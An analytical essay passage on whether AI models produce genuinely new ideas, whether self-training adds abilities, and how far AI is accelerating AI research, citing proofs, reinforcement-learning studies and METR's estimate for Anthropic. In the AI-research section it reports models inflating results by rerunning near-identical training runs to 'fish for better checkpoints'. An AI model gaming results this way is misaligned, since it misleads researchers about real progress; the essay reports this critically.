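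The evidence since August is mixed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls two of OpenAI's solutions "deeply creative", but both rely on a favourite trick of Sauer's own. The model's contribution was to apply it to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". OpenAI's October result on the Riemann zeta function, which came before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also builds on known methods. Leech and colleagues report that its paper proves a new sieve but describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, saw a completely new construction in OpenAI's proof of it.

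Outsiders can never be certain that an idea a model produces is absent from its training data. Gowers points out that a seemingly original method may come from an obscure paper. The same is true of people, who sometimes reinvent what they once read, but a model is trained on far more text than a person reads.

### Do the proofs refute the limit?

On one reading, they do. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people respond to each achievement by saying that nobody ever doubted it and naming something else that AI can't do. Misra's claim that a model can only navigate existing mathematics is vulnerable to this complaint, because Misra had not said where existing mathematics ends before these proofs arrived. Someone who now counts the Riemann hypothesis as part of existing mathematics is choosing the boundary to fit the results.

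On the other reading, the limit never excluded proofs from accepted axioms. Zahavy can say this without changing his claim, because his paper already granted in January that models were mastering formal proof. People also supplied the problems. In the reactions that Proofs and Prompts collected, Nicholas Williams observes that mathematicians must also work out what the good conjectures should be.

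*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) gives an example of work that a count of solved problems would miss. David Bessis, a former research mathematician, describes one of his best theorems as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. The achievement was finding the right concepts, after which the proof took a few pages. Models would give much stronger evidence of this ability by introducing concepts or conjectures that mathematicians adopt for their own work than by solving another famous problem.

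DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it. This is a serious concern about the future of mathematics, but it doesn't bear on whether a model produced a new idea, because a proof can contain one before anyone understands it. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the October papers could use them for all sorts of other things.

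The second reading is correct about what the proofs show, since none of them tests whether a model can invent a new physical premise. But it makes the limit far narrower than the slogan that models "do not create" implies. If proving the Riemann hypothesis counts as navigation, so does almost everything mathematicians have done in 160 years of trying to prove it. The limit would then rule out only discoveries that replace a framework, which most scientists never make.

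The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also a poor test of what a model can do alone, because Levent Alpöge guided the work. The October release is a better test of that, although OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results.

### Can the manifold be defined?

The two readings would be easier to compare if "manifold" were defined precisely enough to tell which ideas lie inside it. The obvious definitions don't work. For example, if the manifold contains every text to which the model gives a positive probability, it contains all texts, and no model could leave it.

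One could instead define the manifold as everything that follows logically from the training data. New theorems would then seem to fall inside it and new physical laws outside, as Misra and Zahavy want. But the internet is full of contradictions, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so this manifold would also contain everything. Restricting it to what follows from an agreed set of axioms solves that problem but makes the manifold too easy to leave. A model could do so by writing a useless claim that contradicts Newton, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

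A better definition would measure how far an idea lies from the training data instead of drawing a boundary. Levine and colleagues have done something similar with nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, measuring how surprising each was to talkie. The surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Researchers could do the same with later scientific ideas to estimate how far each lies from the earlier literature.

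Nonsense is surprising too, so the definition must also measure how much an idea helps to predict later observations. Suppose a new theory carries 300 bits of surprise, and a reader who accepts it finds the next decade of measurements 5,000 bits less surprising. The theory is both new and valuable. A restatement of Newton would carry little surprise and would not improve the reader's predictions. The inverse-cube law would be very surprising but would make predictions worse.

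Under this definition, researchers could measure a system's ability to create by how far it can get from its training data, in a given amount of computing time, while still producing ideas that save more bits than it takes to state them. The results would depend on the model used as the yardstick and on how the theory was worded. For example, a new word such as "spacetime" would add surprise even if the idea were familiar.

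Mathematics has no measurements to predict, so the saving would have to be something else, such as how much a new result shortens other proofs. Citations are a crude early sign of this. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in OpenAI's October release already cite its result on the zeta function.

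## Does self-training add abilities or only bring out existing ones?

A model that occasionally finds a new proof could train on its successes and perhaps find the next one more easily. People who expect runaway improvement think such training gives models new abilities, while sceptics think it only makes them more reliable at what they could already do. The evidence differs for the three loops described earlier: training on a model's own text, training on outputs that pass a check, and AI research into better training methods.

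### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiment on unfiltered self-training in Nature in 2024. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then had it rewrite the training set by reading 64 tokens at a time and writing the next 64. They trained another model on this output and repeated the process for several generations. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict as the real next one, rose from about 20 to 28, or half a bit per token. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

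Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers don't throw away their old data each time they train a model. They trained small transformers on simple children's stories in repeated rounds. The loss on real stories kept rising when each round's synthetic stories replaced the earlier ones, but not when they were added to the earlier data.

They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a much simpler model. When new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after 100 rounds is 100 times that of the first. If the data accumulates instead, round n adds at most 1/n² of the first round's error, so the total error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first round. With batches of equal size, real data makes up half of the accumulated data, then a third, then a quarter. Zenil's corrected condition allows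 these shares.

Zhang and colleagues cite a less reassuring result by Dohmatob and colleagues, that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The two results are compatible because an error can stay within a fixed bound from round to round without shrinking as the data grows. A model trained on a web full of AI text might therefore stop improving without collapsing.

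None of these experiments gave the models a way to pick out their better outputs. Zhang and colleagues write that when models do this by criticising their own answers, the gains usually level off after a few rounds. They also cite a 2024 finding that models often reason worse after revising their work without outside feedback.

Models can do much better by selecting text that other people wrote. Yang and colleagues describe a system that uses a scoring model to choose which web pages to download for training. It reached over 95% of the best achievable performance while fetching only 21% of the pages. The new information comes from the web, and the scoring model only helps find it.

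### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Training on verified outputs clearly raises success rates, but researchers dispute where the extra successes come from. They study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. If reinforcement learning then raises its pass@1 to 90%, the model usually solves a problem that it could already solve occasionally.

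In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained on checkable problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training had mostly selected reasoning the base models could already produce.

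A trained model can score lower than its base model when both get several attempts at each problem, because training narrows its range of answers. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, while the trained version always solves the first and never the second. With one attempt, the average score is 10% for the base model and 50% for the trained one. With seven attempts, of which only one has to succeed, the base model averages 52% and the trained one still averages 50%.

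Some of the base models' successes may be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading successful attempts at the hardest questions in an easier benchmark, and found sound reasoning for 24 of 25. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME even at large k. Another language model judged the reasoning, so this result depends on that model's reliability.

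The clearest sign that training can bring out existing abilities comes from an experiment in which Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded answers at random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, yet they raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing, so the result reflects that Qwen model more than reinforcement learning in general.

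Longer training has produced evidence that self-training can add abilities. Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) used a method they called ProRL to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. The trained model often solved some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt, including a type of puzzle that was not in the training set. On mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, pass@k at large k sometimes stayed the same or fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. In follow-up work, Nvidia researchers reported that progress stalled after about 3,000 steps and resumed when the model made hundreds of attempts at each problem instead of 16.

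### Why a finite number of attempts can't show that an ability was absent

Suppose a base model solves a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts. In a test of 256 attempts, it would fail every time with 97% probability, so it would look incapable. If the model makes 16,000 attempts during training, there is an 80% chance that at least one will succeed and can be rewarded. The trained model might then solve the puzzle every time, and a researcher who saw only the two test results would conclude that it had gained a new ability.

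A language model gives every text some probability, so no correct solution is strictly absent from it. Allowing more attempts only lowers how likely a solution must be to count as already present. A more useful measure is how many attempts the model needs on average. Nobody can use an answer that appears once in a billion attempts, so training that makes it appear half the time adds an ability for any practical purpose.

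A late 2025 study by Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue suggests why experiments on reinforcement learning disagree. They pretrained a small model on artificial arithmetic problems so that they could control all of its training data. Reinforcement learning on problems the model had already mastered raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, it raised both. The training problems therefore have to be hard enough to leave room for improvement but easy enough for the model to solve occasionally. This could explain why ProRL gained most on unfamiliar puzzles and least on familiar mathematics.

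In the other study, Lifan Yuan and colleagues first taught a model a set of invented text operations. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two operations then helped the model with longer combinations it had not practised, whereas practice on single operations did not. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine its skills, though the model had to know the separate operations beforehand.

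Training that makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do can give it the ability to complete long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time.

### Agents that do AI research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI can improve training methods. The group asked two models to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their techniques with SDPO, a recent human method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither model had read the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors and no internet access.

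GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by reusing earlier methods, while Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's share would be 35% if we ignored how much its method slowed training. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper, but they also fell short of its results. Carrying out an idea is therefore part of the difficulty, along with thinking of one.

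Both of the original models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This works because scores vary by chance. If they have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points even if the new method does nothing. A research loop that accepted such results without checking could report steady progress when its methods had not improved.

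SDPO is a demanding comparison because it is a published success, and most ideas that human researchers try don't work. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have achieved only a small part of SDPO's gain. The test covers only one innovation.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a broader range of research skills. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

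The agents did all the engineering without help, but human reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, similar to those of the original authors, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for model use. Their own AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

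With only two papers, the study can't show how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would remove that bias, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. This would amount to measuring pass@k with reviewers as an unreliable verifier. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one of ten submissions would be accepted 89% of the time.

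Agents do much better when a program can score their work. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human baselines, including one on training a small language model as fast as possible. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an AI system sped up code used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human versions. The experts who set the task found its strategy similar to the best human ones, "but executed better". But people developed Muon, a new optimisation method that cut the training time of the small language model by 21%.

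### METR's estimate

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied the pace of progress at Anthropic, which uses such agents. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

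The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The table gives METR's estimates of the new pace relative to the old, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
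| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone would fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. But scores from unreleased models make a lasting change more likely.

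METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the current pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. Outsiders can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers accelerate.

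Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's estimate. In August, the company reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones.

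In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treats this as very loose evidence. In a randomised trial of experienced programmers in early 2025, METR (2025) found that AI tools made tasks take 19% longer, although the programmers thought the tools were helping. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows that people's impressions of how much they help can be unreliable.

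### Why the two findings are compatible

A twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain in progress could both be real. Cotra (2026) shows why with a simple model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better algorithms and more training compute both contribute to progress. If algorithms contributed half of it before and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, and computing power for experiments grows as before, tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour.

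The factor of nine depends heavily on the assumption that discovery grows with the square root of labour. If discovery grew with labour to the power of 0.7, tripling discovery would take only about five times as much labour. Cotra adds that each new improvement is harder to find than the last, so AI's help must keep growing just to hold the faster pace.

People still direct the research behind METR's estimate. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training at the time of the assessment, although researchers reported early signs of this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were good at this kind of engineering but poor at choosing directions and judging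 results, which people at Anthropic can do for them.

Suppose a project takes 60 days of engineering and 40 days of judgement. If agents make the engineering ten times faster, the project takes 46 days instead of 100, so research moves 2.2 times as fast even though no agent could finish a project alone. A company working this way is using AI to improve AI, but each system does not build the next by itself, because people and outside tests supply part of every step.

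The two kinds of evidence also concern different models and tasks. Anthropic's researchers use unreleased models that are stronger than those in the July and October tests, and AECI measures well-specified tasks, where progress may be fastest. The failures of public agents therefore don't cast much doubt on METR's estimate, but that estimate is also not evidence that agents can now do open-ended research.

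### Telling acceleration from saturation

A doubling in the pace of research is consistent with very different later speed-ups. In the example of the 100-day project, infinitely fast engineering would still leave 40 days of judgement, so research could never move more than 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's model has no such ceiling. If AI made labour 100 times as productive, discovery would be ten times as fast. The two models give similar results for a modest speed-up but diverge as AI improves, so researchers could distinguish them by measuring labour and progress over several generations of AI.

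AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by members of the team behind the July study, expects rapid gains on narrow tasks but doubts that these will lead to explosive progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These measurements would help to decide between the two expectations:

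| Measurement | If acceleration continues | If progress saturates |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement, adjusted for growth in training compute | Keeps rising with each generation of models | Levels off or falls back |
| Labour and experiments needed to double the efficiency of training | Grow more slowly than research capacity | Grow faster than research capacity |
| Agents' scores on unpublished research questions | Rise along with benchmark scores | Stay low while benchmark scores rise |
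| Agents' results after a month without human guidance | Keep improving | Stall after the first few days |

Measuring the pace requires a scale with no upper limit. One candidate is effective compute, which METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines as the increase in computing power that older methods would have needed to match a newer model. Doubling both training compute and algorithmic efficiency quadruples effective compute. Researchers still need difficult tasks to determine when two models match, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

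Labour is even harder to measure, because people misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. A better method would be to randomly assign whole research projects to teams using either the newest internal model or the previous one, then compare how long each team takes to produce an improvement that outsiders can reproduce.
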